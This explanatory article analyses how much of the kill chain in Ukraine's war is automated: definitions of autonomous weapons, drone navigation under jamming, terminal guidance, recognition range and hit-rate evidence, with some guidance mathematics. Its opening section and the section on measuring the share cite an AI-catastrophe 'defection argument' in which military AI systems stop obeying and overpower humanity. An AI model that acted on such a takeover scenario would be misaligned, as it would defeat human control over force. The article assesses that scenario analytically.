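# How far military force has been automated since the war in Ukraine

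## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and why the share matters

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Navies have had such weapons for decades. The subject has become more important since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because both armies came to rely on drones and radio jamming repeatedly cuts them off from their pilots. Engineers have therefore moved parts of the pilot's work into onboard software. Over the same years, Israeli forces have used software to propose targets, and the United States has funded weapons that need fewer people.

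The extent of military automation also matters for AI safety. Some writers on AI catastrophe argue that AI systems already running military and economic functions could all stop obeying at once and overpower humanity (the defection argument). That would require much of the world's armed force to be under machine control. The share that already is depends on what counts as control: steering a drone, recognising a truck in its camera image, choosing that truck over another, or setting off the warhead.

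### Uncrewed, automated and autonomous

An uncrewed system is a vehicle or aircraft with nobody aboard, though a person may still steer it at every moment. Pilots usually control FPV drones this way. These are small, cheap aircraft that the pilot flies using the drone's own camera, usually into the target. Automation is also common on crewed machines. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military robotics, notes in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (War on the Rocks) that some military aircraft take the controls from a disoriented pilot who is about to fly into the ground.

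"Autonomous" is the hardest of the three words because people use it for different things. Scharre lists how closely a human supervises the machine, how complex the machine is, and which task it performs. When classifying by complexity, people tend to call a tripwire automatic and a programmable thermostat automated, and some reserve "autonomous" for a machine whose behaviour nobody could predict by inspecting its code. Scharre finds no clear boundaries between these categories, and complexity is a poor guide to danger. A mine and a toaster both run on a simple switch with nobody supervising, but they perform different tasks. Scharre therefore considers it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the function. Likewise, an "autonomous share", meaning the fraction of weapons or strikes in which a machine does a step alone, is useless unless we know which step.

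Ukrainian sources often don't distinguish autonomous weapons from remotely controlled ones. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. According to the report, Ukraine has no definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy, and its military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned". In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and first-person-view (FPV) drones, and no infantry. It was the first fully uncrewed operation of the war, but people steered the machines remotely throughout. Some officials are more exact. According to the headline of Euromaidan Press's *AI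 makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain* (2026), Danylo Tsvok, a senior Ukrainian defence AI official, spoke of automating only parts of an attack.

Manufacturers have their own reasons to use the word "autonomous" loosely. Yamada and Schaefer (2025), in *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost*, complain that vendors apply it to anything from an advanced autopilot upwards. They are executives at two defence companies, Booz Allen and Shield AI, and acknowledge a commercial interest.

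### One attack on a truck

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find, identify, track, decide, strike and assess. When an FPV drone attacks a supply truck, people usually do most of this work. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) puts the crew for one such drone at three to six people. The crew has a pilot for each drone in the group, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to strike.

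A reconnaissance drone with its own pilot films a road and sends the video to Delta, Ukraine's command software. Algorithms there rank the incoming streams by how much is happening in them, so analysts are less likely to spend time watching empty fields. People still do most of the classifying, and in this case an analyst identifies a military truck. The reconnaissance crew tracks it by keeping the camera on it, and the commander decides to attack. An FPV pilot then flies a drone into the truck by hand, unless jamming cuts the link. The reconnaissance crew assesses the result, and someone logs a destroyed vehicle on the digital map.

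The same FPV drone can also carry a vision module, which Ukrainian firms sell as a chip with software and sometimes a camera, about the size of a bar of soap. ZIR System's module recognises trucks, tanks, infantry and several other classes of object, and locks on from 1 kilometre away. Once it has locked on to a truck, the software follows the truck and steers the drone, and jamming no longer stops the attack. The software therefore handles tracking and the final part of the strike, and helps with identification. A person still decides that the truck should be hit; CSIS found that engagement decisions in Ukraine remained with people.

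A further change would remove that person too. Someone could send the drone to a stretch of road with orders to hit any truck there, and software would do everything from the search to the explosion. ZIR System is working towards this, with missions that an operator uploads before launch to make the drone find and attack targets inside a set zone. The two versions might use the same aircraft, camera and chip, and differ only in whether a person picked the truck.

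### The American definitions

The American definitions draw the line in the same place. They come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive first issued in 2012. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise it. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets" by itself after activation, with no more input from an operator. (The 2012 text said "human operator"; Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new version drops "human", so quotations differ.) Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

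Most public debate instead uses the terms human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the two sets of terms as follows.

| Category | Who or what selects the target | Operator's part after activation | Loop phrase | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Varies; none for some missiles | Human in the loop | Fire-and-forget missile |
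| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Can watch and stop it | Human on the loop | Ship defence gun in automatic mode |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | None | Human out of the loop | Drone sent to hit any truck in a zone |

Under the American definition, a weapon is semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. Software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. A force could therefore automate nearly the whole kill chain without owning any weapons that count as autonomous.

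The classification then depends on what counts as a specific group. The directive's examples are a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla of ships; a general class, or a model of tank, does not qualify. A weapon ordered to hit trucks in general, rather than a particular convoy, is therefore not semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover, as formations under drone attack tend to do. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

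Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends as much on its operating rules as on its engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must approve or abort each attack. That makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous in use. A change in orders could therefore change a count of weapons by category, even if the hardware stayed the same.

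American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the phrase does not appear in the text and was left out deliberately. The directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can meet that requirement by authorising a weapon before launch. Horowitz would drop the loop language altogether because it suggests continuous supervision, which many ordinary missiles have never had. He wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, but he is right about the directive's wording. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attack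 are exempt from that extra review.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* also dealt with jamming. If an uncrewed platform with semi-autonomous weapons lost its link, it was not to engage targets that no authorised operator had selected. Drones in Ukraine lose their links constantly, so a rule like this has a large effect on how much target selection machines do there.

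These are one country's definitions, and there is no agreed international one. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments took a step towards an agreement on such weapons, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the states agreed only to work on an "instrument" with no clear content or legal status.

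### Old weapons that choose for themselves

Machines have been selecting targets, as the American definition understands it, for at least four decades. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft, since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode that engages threats faster than a human could when too many arrive for a person to follow. American ships have used the Phalanx in recent years against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Israel's Harpy, from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, in this case an enemy radar transmitter, and dives on it. Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Mines are older and simpler, and they explode without a person deciding to attack, but the Pentagon's directive excludes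 them.

The Phalanx and the Harpy work because their targets are easy to tell apart from everything else. Few harmless objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile, and a military radar can be identified by the signals it transmits. Mines don't distinguish targets from anything else, which is a large part of what is wrong with them. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to use well on a "cleaner" battlefield, so he expects ships and aircraft to be more plausible targets than individual people.

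A truck on a country road is much harder to target. It gives off no radar beam, may be parked under trees, and looks a lot like a civilian truck, so a weapon has to recognise it by sight. Machine vision can now do this, within limits, on chips cheap enough to throw away with the drone. CSIS describes Ukrainian developers training small models on small datasets, often with open-source vision software, so that the models run on inexpensive hardware. The drones that could carry them are already mass-produced. Ukraine built about 2 million drones in 2024, including more than 1.5 million FPV drones. This combination of cheap machine vision and mass production is new since 2022, and it could spread machine engagement from a few specialised weapons to the most common weapon at the front.

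### Four ways to measure the share

The simplest measure is the share of weapons bought. In 2024 Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI enhancements, about 0.5 per cent of that year's output. Purchase figures are relatively easy to find, but they do not show whether crews switched the software on.

The share of strikes reflects actual fighting more closely than the share of purchases does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* estimates that drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, but human pilots control most of those drones. The autonomous share of strikes covers only those in which software did the named step. That share can be much larger than the autonomous share of purchases, because autonomy can make a drone more likely to hit its target. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If 0.5 per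 cent of drones had it, every drone flew once, and the success rates were 15 and 75 per cent, the midpoints of those ranges, the drones with autonomous navigation would score about 2.5 per cent of the hits, five times their share of the fleet.

One measure of autonomy is the share of steps in the kill chain that are automated for a given type of weapon. For an FPV drone with a vision module, the share is roughly two out of six. The weakness of this measure is that it gives every step equal weight, although the decision to attack matters far more to human control than tracking does.

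The last measure is the number of people needed per weapon, which is three to six for an FPV drone. This number can stay the same while the other measures rise. Ukraine could fit every drone it buys with a module for terminal guidance (software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a chosen target), and the share of strikes in which a machine chose the target could still be zero, with each drone needing the same crew. By contrast, the Phalanx in automatic mode handles everything from detection to firing, but it defends one ship at close range and adds almost nothing to a country's share of strikes. Crew size may be the most important measure for the defection argument, because software that stopped obeying could do little with an FPV drone that still needed an engineer to prepare its payload.

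## Navigation without satellites or a radio link

Flying the route to the target was the most urgent of the pilot's tasks to automate, and the easiest. A remotely piloted drone finds its position from satellite signals and receives steering commands over a radio link, and jamming can block both. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a valuable vehicle or gun within 200 to 300 metres, and larger generator-powered ones that cover much wider areas. A strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide runs along the border. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Even without jamming, hills, buildings and the horizon block the operator's signal, so a drone sent deep into Russia needs either relays or some ability to fly by itself.

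Flying a route involves no decision to kill, so an army can automate it without settling who may choose targets. Hobbyists were already using ArduPilot, a free open-source autopilot that could follow a list of map points long before ZIR System built its targeting module around it.

### Waypoints and inertial sensors

The simplest method is to follow a list of waypoints. Planners enter their coordinates and heights before launch. In flight, the autopilot compares the drone's position with the next waypoint and works out the heading, height and speed needed to reach it. Ukrainian long-range routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, because they wind around Russian air defences. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, told CSIS that the plan for one mission runs to 15–20 pages and covers the flight minute by minute.

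An autopilot needs the drone's correct position to follow a list of waypoints. False satellite signals (spoofing) can do more harm than jamming, because the drone keeps flying to the wrong place. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Lithuania described how Moscow was steering Ukrainian drones onto allied territory. If Russia did this by spoofing, some Ukrainian drones must still have been relying heavily on satellite navigation.

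Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so jamming, darkness and cloud do not affect it. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure rotation. Software adds up the accelerations to get the drone's speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance and direction from the launch point. The position error grows with time because the software also adds up small sensor errors at both steps. A constant accelerometer error of size *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes and 7.2 kilometres after twenty.

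Better sensors slow this drift. Militarnyi's *New MOKH Module for Autonomous Navigation Appears in Geran Drones* (2026) reports that since late summer 2026, Ukrainian specialists have been finding a new module called MOKH in Gerans, Russia's versions of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. It contains an American magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field. According to h.ua's *Росія розробляє оптичну та магнітну навігацію для дронів і ракет* (2026), it works alongside the inertial unit and reduces gyroscope drift.

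Some FPV drones have a cruder fallback. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting module, has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. A pilot who sees the signal failing can switch on cruise mode, let the drone cross the jammed area and take over again on the other side. This mode stops the drone from crashing but does not calculate its position.

### Using the ground as a reference

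Visual odometry estimates movement from successive camera frames. The software picks out distinctive points on the ground, such as the corner of a roof, and measures how far each has shifted in the next frame. It uses the gyroscopes to remove the shift caused by the drone tilting. For a camera pointing straight down, the distance travelled is roughly the drone's height multiplied by the shift in pixels, divided by the camera's focal length in pixels. At a height of 100 metres and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a shift of 50 pixels means the drone has moved 5 metres. If the height reading is 5 per cent too high, every calculated distance will be 5 per cent too long.

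Visual odometry estimates movement, which the software adds to the last known position, so errors still build up. The method also needs texture on the ground. Open water, fresh snow and darkness offer few points to follow, and low cloud hides the ground. Cameras pick up fewer features from higher up, so Skydio, an American manufacturer, could at first use visual odometry only below 30 metres. It later raised the limit to 300 metres.

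Matching the ground to stored images removes the accumulated error instead of only slowing its growth. Before launch, planners load images of the terrain along the route, tagged with coordinates. In flight, a downward-facing camera photographs the ground, and the software searches the stored images around the inertial system's rough position for the best match. The difference between the matched position and the inertial estimate is the navigation error, and the autopilot corrects for it.

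Suppose, for illustration, that a drone's position error grows by 1 per cent of the distance flown. After 100 kilometres without terrain matching, the drone is 1 kilometre off. If it matches the terrain every 10 kilometres, and each match is exact, the error never exceeds about 100 metres. One failed match would let it reach 200 metres. Frequent matches also make the next match easier, because the drone has a smaller area to search. If it could be 1 kilometre off in any direction, it has to search a square covering 4 square kilometres. An error of 100 metres reduces that to 0.04 square kilometres, which will contain far fewer lookalike crossroads.

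The idea is decades old. The American Tomahawk cruise missile uses such a system, called DSMAC, and Russia's Kh-101 missile has a similar one. The parts are now cheaper. *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes a Russian unit called Susanin, which runs on a small Chinese computer comparable to a Raspberry Pi in the drone that Ukrainian intelligence examined. The reference pictures can be cheap too. Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says in NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) that ordinary Google images are good enough for basic orientation.

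According to Kryzhanivska, who draws partly on Russian Telegram channels, crews prepare Susanin differently for each type of terrain. Over cities it uses straight lines and sharp contrasts, and over plains it uses roads, power lines and riverbeds. In hilly country, shadows make landmarks harder to recognise, so the drone relies mainly on its inertial system. Water, desert and steppe, which covers much of southern and eastern Ukraine, are "dead zones", where planners leave out checkpoints or place them at the edges. If the software finds no reliable match at a checkpoint, the drone continues to the next one using inertial navigation.

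Fog, heavy rain and haze also defeat image matching, and floods, felled forests or new buildings can make the stored pictures out of date. Snow also defeats software that was not trained on winter scenes, as Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* points out. Kryzhanivska describes Susanin as mainly a daytime system, but Beskrestnov, quoted in 24 Канал's *Украина может вернуться к светомаскировке* (2026), says it can recognise road lamps and lit settlements at night. Both could be true, since the system would have good landmarks at night only where there are lights. Beskrestnov has raised the possibility of blacking out Ukraine's roads if such drones attack in large numbers at night.

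Russia is also studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field, according to *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026). This method would require a large magnetic survey first, but unlike image matching, it would not depend on daylight or clear weather.

### Systems in use

The best-known Western product is the Visual Positioning System made by Vermeer, a New York company with staff in Kyiv. It uses an Nvidia computer to match images from ordinary or infrared cameras to two- or three-dimensional maps. DroneLife (2025) reports that Ukraine's armed forces have used it under jamming. Brian Streem, Vermeer's chief executive, puts the cost at roughly $20,000 per aircraft in DroneXL's *Vermeer Bets American Strike Drones Are Useless Without a GPS Replacement* (2026). The number in service is unclear because the "40-50 drones" Streem cites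 in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Use Vermeer Optical Navigation System* could mean individual aircraft or different models. Streem told Euromaidan Press that image matching was only one of dozens of things that had to work together, including pressure sensors and flight controllers.

More has been published about the performance of Shield AI's V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone. Its software combines readings from cameras, inertial sensors and satellites, and calculates the position, direction and speed that fit them best. In a 2024 test in Ukraine, the aircraft flew successfully with seven powerful jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 kilometres behind the front and flew it another 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian Buk air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. Ukraine ordered more than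 200 Shield AI drones when the company could build 120 a year. The mission is good evidence that the navigation can work in combat, but it was a single mission supported by the company's engineers, and the V-BAT located the target for another weapon rather than attacking it.

Such demonstrations are better evidence here than CSIS's success rates for drones with autonomous navigation. Those rates also cover steering onto a chosen target, so they do not measure how well any of these methods gets a drone to the right area.

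Russia has extended image matching from smaller drones to long-range ones. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), describes the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that entered serial production in May 2025. Russian experts claimed that its autopilot used preloaded maps and image recognition. ISW judged at the time that neither side was using AI-equipped drones at scale. In September 2026, Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Begin Using New Geran-5 Version With Autonomous Optical Navigation* (2026) reported the first use of the jet-powered Geran-5 with the Susanin optical navigation system. The drone can carry 90 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres. Russian sources claim that it is accurate to within a few metres, but nobody outside Russia appears to have tested this. Ukrainian intelligence has also found Susanin in the Geran-4. There are no reliable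 public figures for how many Gerans carry it.

Russia also continues to use satellite navigation. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine found a jam-resistant 12-channel Kometa receiver in one Geran variant. Larger antennas have made the receivers even harder to jam. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* that Ukraine now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed. Gerans with Susanin still carry satellite and inertial navigation, so a defender has to defeat all three systems.

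### How much each type of weapon flies itself

Automation has gone furthest in long-range drones, since no ordinary radio link reaches from Ukraine to a refinery 1,000 kilometres away. CSIS considers autonomous navigation indispensable for them, but people still control part of the flight where they can. At the end of 2024, the Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, flew only parts of its route by itself, and its operators steered most of the final approach. Ukrainian officials would not explain how they kept the link. Russia is also automating the navigation of its long-range drones while restoring human control over them. It has been fitting Gerans with mesh modems, radios that pass signals from one drone or ground relay to the next. Beskrestnov suspects that hidden relays in Kyiv let Russian operators adjust flight paths during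 an attack.

Middle-strike drones, which hit targets tens to a few hundred kilometres behind the front, vary more. The American-made Hornet costs $5,000 and carries 5 kilograms over 200 kilometres, according to *Inside Ukraine’s most disruptive deep strike battlefield weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026). 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026) reported in September that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 of them in three months. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin dismisses the Hornet's "smart AI" and says that it uses preset algorithms. Kuzyakin has an interest in belittling the weapon, but even in his account, software does the navigation. A Vermeer unit would cost four times as much as the whole Hornet, so mass-produced drones need a much cheaper way to navigate.

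The electric version of Russia's V2U drone has a range of 40–60 kilometres. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found that examples recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem. Nobody can steer these drones after launch. They fly low using a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles.

FPV drones are the least automated. Their pilots are usually close enough for a direct link, and many now use a cable instead of a radio. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70 per cent of the FPV drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. The share may differ in the rest of Ukraine's forces. The cable adds weight and shortens the flight, but it cannot be jammed, and the pilot keeps control until the drone explodes. Developers of FPV software have also given priority to other features. The Fourth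 Law, a Ukrainian company, put navigation without satellites fourth on a five-stage plan, after automatic steering onto a target, bomb dropping and target recognition.

A high autonomous share for navigation would therefore be weak evidence about who controls the use of force. A Tomahawk navigates itself for hundreds of kilometres to a building that a person chose, and a Geran with Susanin does much the same. The Geran's crew loads images of particular terrain before each flight, and an error in the matching software would be more likely to make the drone miss than to direct it to another target. The people who choose the destination and plan the route have much more control over the attack than the software that follows the route.

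Automated navigation changes when people exercise control over an attack. Without a link, nobody can call the drone back if civilians arrive at the target or the intelligence turns out to be wrong, so the last human decision comes before launch. Automated navigation also lets operators send a drone where they can't control it and leave the choice of target to software.

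## Target recognition and guidance in the last kilometre

Terminal guidance is the most common use of AI on the battlefield in Ukraine. A pilot marks a target on the screen, and onboard software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if the radio link fails.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one such attack, on the occupied village of Borysivka near the Russian border. A surveillance drone had found signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses. A Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both. For the third attempt, a pilot called Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Lipa pointed its camera at one building, his navigator checked the building against a digital map, and Lipa flipped a switch. The drone lost its connection on the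 way down but still hit the wall. It was unclear whether the explosion had hurt any Russian soldiers.

The radio link to the pilot often fails during the final approach. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, explains that the operator may be 10 kilometres away, so hills and buildings start to block the signal as the drone descends. Without terminal guidance, pilots climb, point the drone at the target and hope that momentum will carry it there. Software that takes over 500 metres from the target can also get a drone through the small area that a portable jammer protects.

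Onboard steering also avoids signal lag, which CSIS reports can be two to three seconds. In that time, a truck driving at 36 kilometres per hour moves 20 to 30 metres.

### Marking and tracking

The VGI-9 module, whose cruise mode carries drones across jammed areas, also provides terminal guidance. The pilot enters a PIN before each mission so that Russian troops who capture the drone can't use its targeting functions. Near the target, an enlarged picture in the corner of the screen helps the pilot see what is there. Once the pilot activates the lock, the software steers the drone towards the selected point. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the course slightly, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank.

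A tracker has to find the same object in every new frame. In the simplest version, the software stores a small patch of the image around the pilot's mark and searches the next frame for the patch that resembles it most. It keeps updating the stored patch because the target's image doubles in width each time the distance halves. But if a tree partly hides a truck, the updated patch can include part of the tree, and the tracker may lose the truck. The Fourth Law, the Ukrainian company with the five-stage plan for autonomy, told CSIS that its module runs one algorithm for tracking and another for flying, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

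A tracker can follow an object without identifying it. The New York Times watched a test of Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics. When the test pilot turned the drone around, he could briefly have locked it onto the van he was sitting in.

Software called a detector identifies objects in the camera image. In some Ukrainian systems, the detector is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over the image to pick out edges, then shapes, then whole objects. The detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "tank", and a confidence score. Developers set a threshold, and the software ignores any box that scores below it.

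Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more targets. A detector that wrongly marks something in one of every thousand frames would produce about two false alarms a minute at 30 frames per second. This is tolerable if a pilot checks each box before attacking, but a drone that attacked the first box it drew would often hit the wrong thing.

### Steering towards a moving target

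The simplest way to steer is to point the drone at the target all the time. Against a moving target this works badly, because the drone keeps turning and ends up chasing from behind. Homing missiles commonly use a better rule, proportional navigation:

*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

Here *a* is the drone's sideways acceleration, *V* is the speed at which it closes on the target, and *ω* is the rate at which the line from drone to target rotates, in radians per second. *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the line does not rotate while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the drone needs no correction. Sailors recognise a coming collision the same way, when another ship gets closer but stays on the same bearing. Ukrainian manufacturers describe their steering only in general terms, so particular modules may use a variant of this rule or a cruder one.

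Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second straight towards a truck that is 500 metres away and driving across its path at 10 metres per second. The line between them rotates at 10/500, or 0.02 radians per second. With *N* = 3, the drone accelerates sideways at 3 × 25 × 0.02 = 1.5 metres per second squared, about 15 per cent of gravity. It keeps turning until it is heading about 24 degrees ahead of the truck. The line then stops rotating, and the drone hits the truck a little over 20 seconds after the lock.

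The rule suits cheap hardware because a camera and gyroscopes can supply most of the measurements it needs. The software measures how fast the target moves across the image and subtracts the part caused by the drone's own rotation. An ordinary camera doesn't measure distance, so the software has to estimate the closing speed, for example from the drone's airspeed. This estimate can be fairly rough, because one that is 25 per cent too high has the same effect as raising *N* from 3 to 3.75, which is still within the usual range. Quadcopters turn by tilting, which also tilts a fixed camera, so the flight software has to keep the target in view during the turn.

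According to CSIS, ZIR System's module can hit targets moving at up to 64 kilometres per hour, with a precision of about 90 centimetres, and the VGI-9 can hit targets moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour. Both limits are high enough to cover most military vehicles driving off-road. Drone operators still speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank but may not hit a spot where the explosion would destroy it.

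### Recognition range

CSIS reports that the range of target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. This is a large improvement because a target covers few pixels at these distances. A camera with a viewing angle *θ* covers a width of 2*R* tan(*θ*/2) at distance *R*, which is 1,155 metres for a 60-degree view at 1 kilometre. If the image is 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers 1.8 metres, and a vehicle 7 metres long, seen from the side, takes up about four pixels.

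| Distance | Width in view | Pixels across a 7 m vehicle | Pixels across a soldier 0.5 m wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 115 m | 39 | 2.8 |
| 300 m | 346 m | 13 | 0.9 |
| 1 km | 1,155 m | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2 km | 2,309 m | 2 | 0.1 |

An AI programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that locking onto a target often depends on pixel density, and that detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels. With this camera, a system could plausibly recognise a truck at 300 metres, but at 1 kilometre the truck is a blur.

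A narrower lens or a higher-resolution sensor can provide the missing detail. A lens with a 20-degree view puts 13 pixels on the vehicle at 1 kilometre, and a 10-degree lens does so at 2 kilometres. At those distances, either lens covers a strip only about 350 metres wide, so someone has to know roughly where to point the camera. A sensor with three times as many pixels in each direction would keep the wide view and give nearly the same detail at 1 kilometre, but the onboard computer would have to process nine times as many pixels per frame. Some of the reported growth in range therefore probably comes from better cameras as well as better recognition software.

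Soldiers on foot are much harder to recognise than vehicles. An engineer told Le Monde that recognising them with confidence is very difficult without advanced optics, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. In the example above, a soldier 300 metres away is less than one pixel wide.

Software can lock onto a target from further away than it can recognise one. The New York Times reports that the first Underdog modules could attack from 400 metres, and that NORDA had extended this range to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. A tracker may be able to follow a few pixels that contrast with the road if the pilot already knows they are a truck. CSIS gives the same maximum range, 2 kilometres, for both recognition and locking, but only recognition would help a drone find a target without a pilot.

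### Small models and combat footage

Terminal guidance was slow to reach cheap drones. Russia put it on the Lancet, a widely used attack drone, and then apparently gave it up, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. Ukrainian companies were still mostly making promises in early 2024, and reports of working systems from Ukraine began to appear that autumn.

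Ukrainian developers made progress by keeping the task narrow. The Institute for the Study of War notes that models for specific, predictable tasks, such as locking onto a target, are easier to put on drones because they need little processing power or memory. Most developers use a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, according to Euromaidan Press. A more powerful computer would weigh more and use more electricity, reducing the drone's range and the amount of explosives it could carry.

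Developers retrain open-source models on footage from the war. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told Breaking Defense that developers often tailor the training data to one sector of the front and one type of drone. Images from a high-flying reconnaissance drone may be of little use for training an FPV drone's model, because they show vehicles from a different angle and distance. The type of camera also affects which images are useful.

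The government keeps this data in Delta, its command software. Volunteers still upload and label much of it, but they now have to use standard categories. Companies can assemble their own datasets and train models on government computers, but they can take away only the finished model. They encrypt it before installing it on drones so that Russia can't easily copy it. Other companies, such as ZIR System, train their software on open-source data.

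Drones record terabytes of footage every day, but much of it is poor. Developers told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling useful clips can be among the most expensive parts of the work. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that a foreign company, Enabled Intelligence, will train targeting models on 500,000 hours of this footage. The number of labelled vehicles would be a more useful figure than the number of hours, because footage of empty fields adds little.

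### Does it raise the hit rate?

The most widely quoted estimate is still from Bondar's CSIS report of March 2025, which puts the hit rate at 70–80 per cent with autonomous navigation and 10–20 per cent without it. If each drone has a probability *p* of hitting, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, or 6.7 drones at 15 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. To have at least a 90 per cent chance of a hit, the unit would need 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher.

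This calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. But a jammer that stops one radio-controlled drone will probably stop the next one too, as happened at Borysivka. Some targets may therefore use up far more than seven ordinary drones, and terminal guidance should help most against those.

Bondar's figures come from interviews. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell drone software, and nobody compared similar crews attacking similar targets with and without it. The report summarises the improvement as three to four times, which fits only the top of its range of success rates for ordinary drones. Starting from 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven to eight times. Skilled pilots gain much less. The report puts their success rate by hand at 30–50 per cent, so reaching 75 per cent would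 be an improvement of 1.5 to 2.5 times.

A better baseline comes from Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who kept statistics during six months on a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. His team hit the intended target and detonated the warhead in 43 per cent of its sorties. The rate falls to 20–30 per cent if the count includes missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming. The figures cover only one team, in one of the most heavily contested sectors, and another weapon had already hit most of its targets. But Jajcay had no commercial interest in the results and was arguing that NATO armies should not buy such drones.

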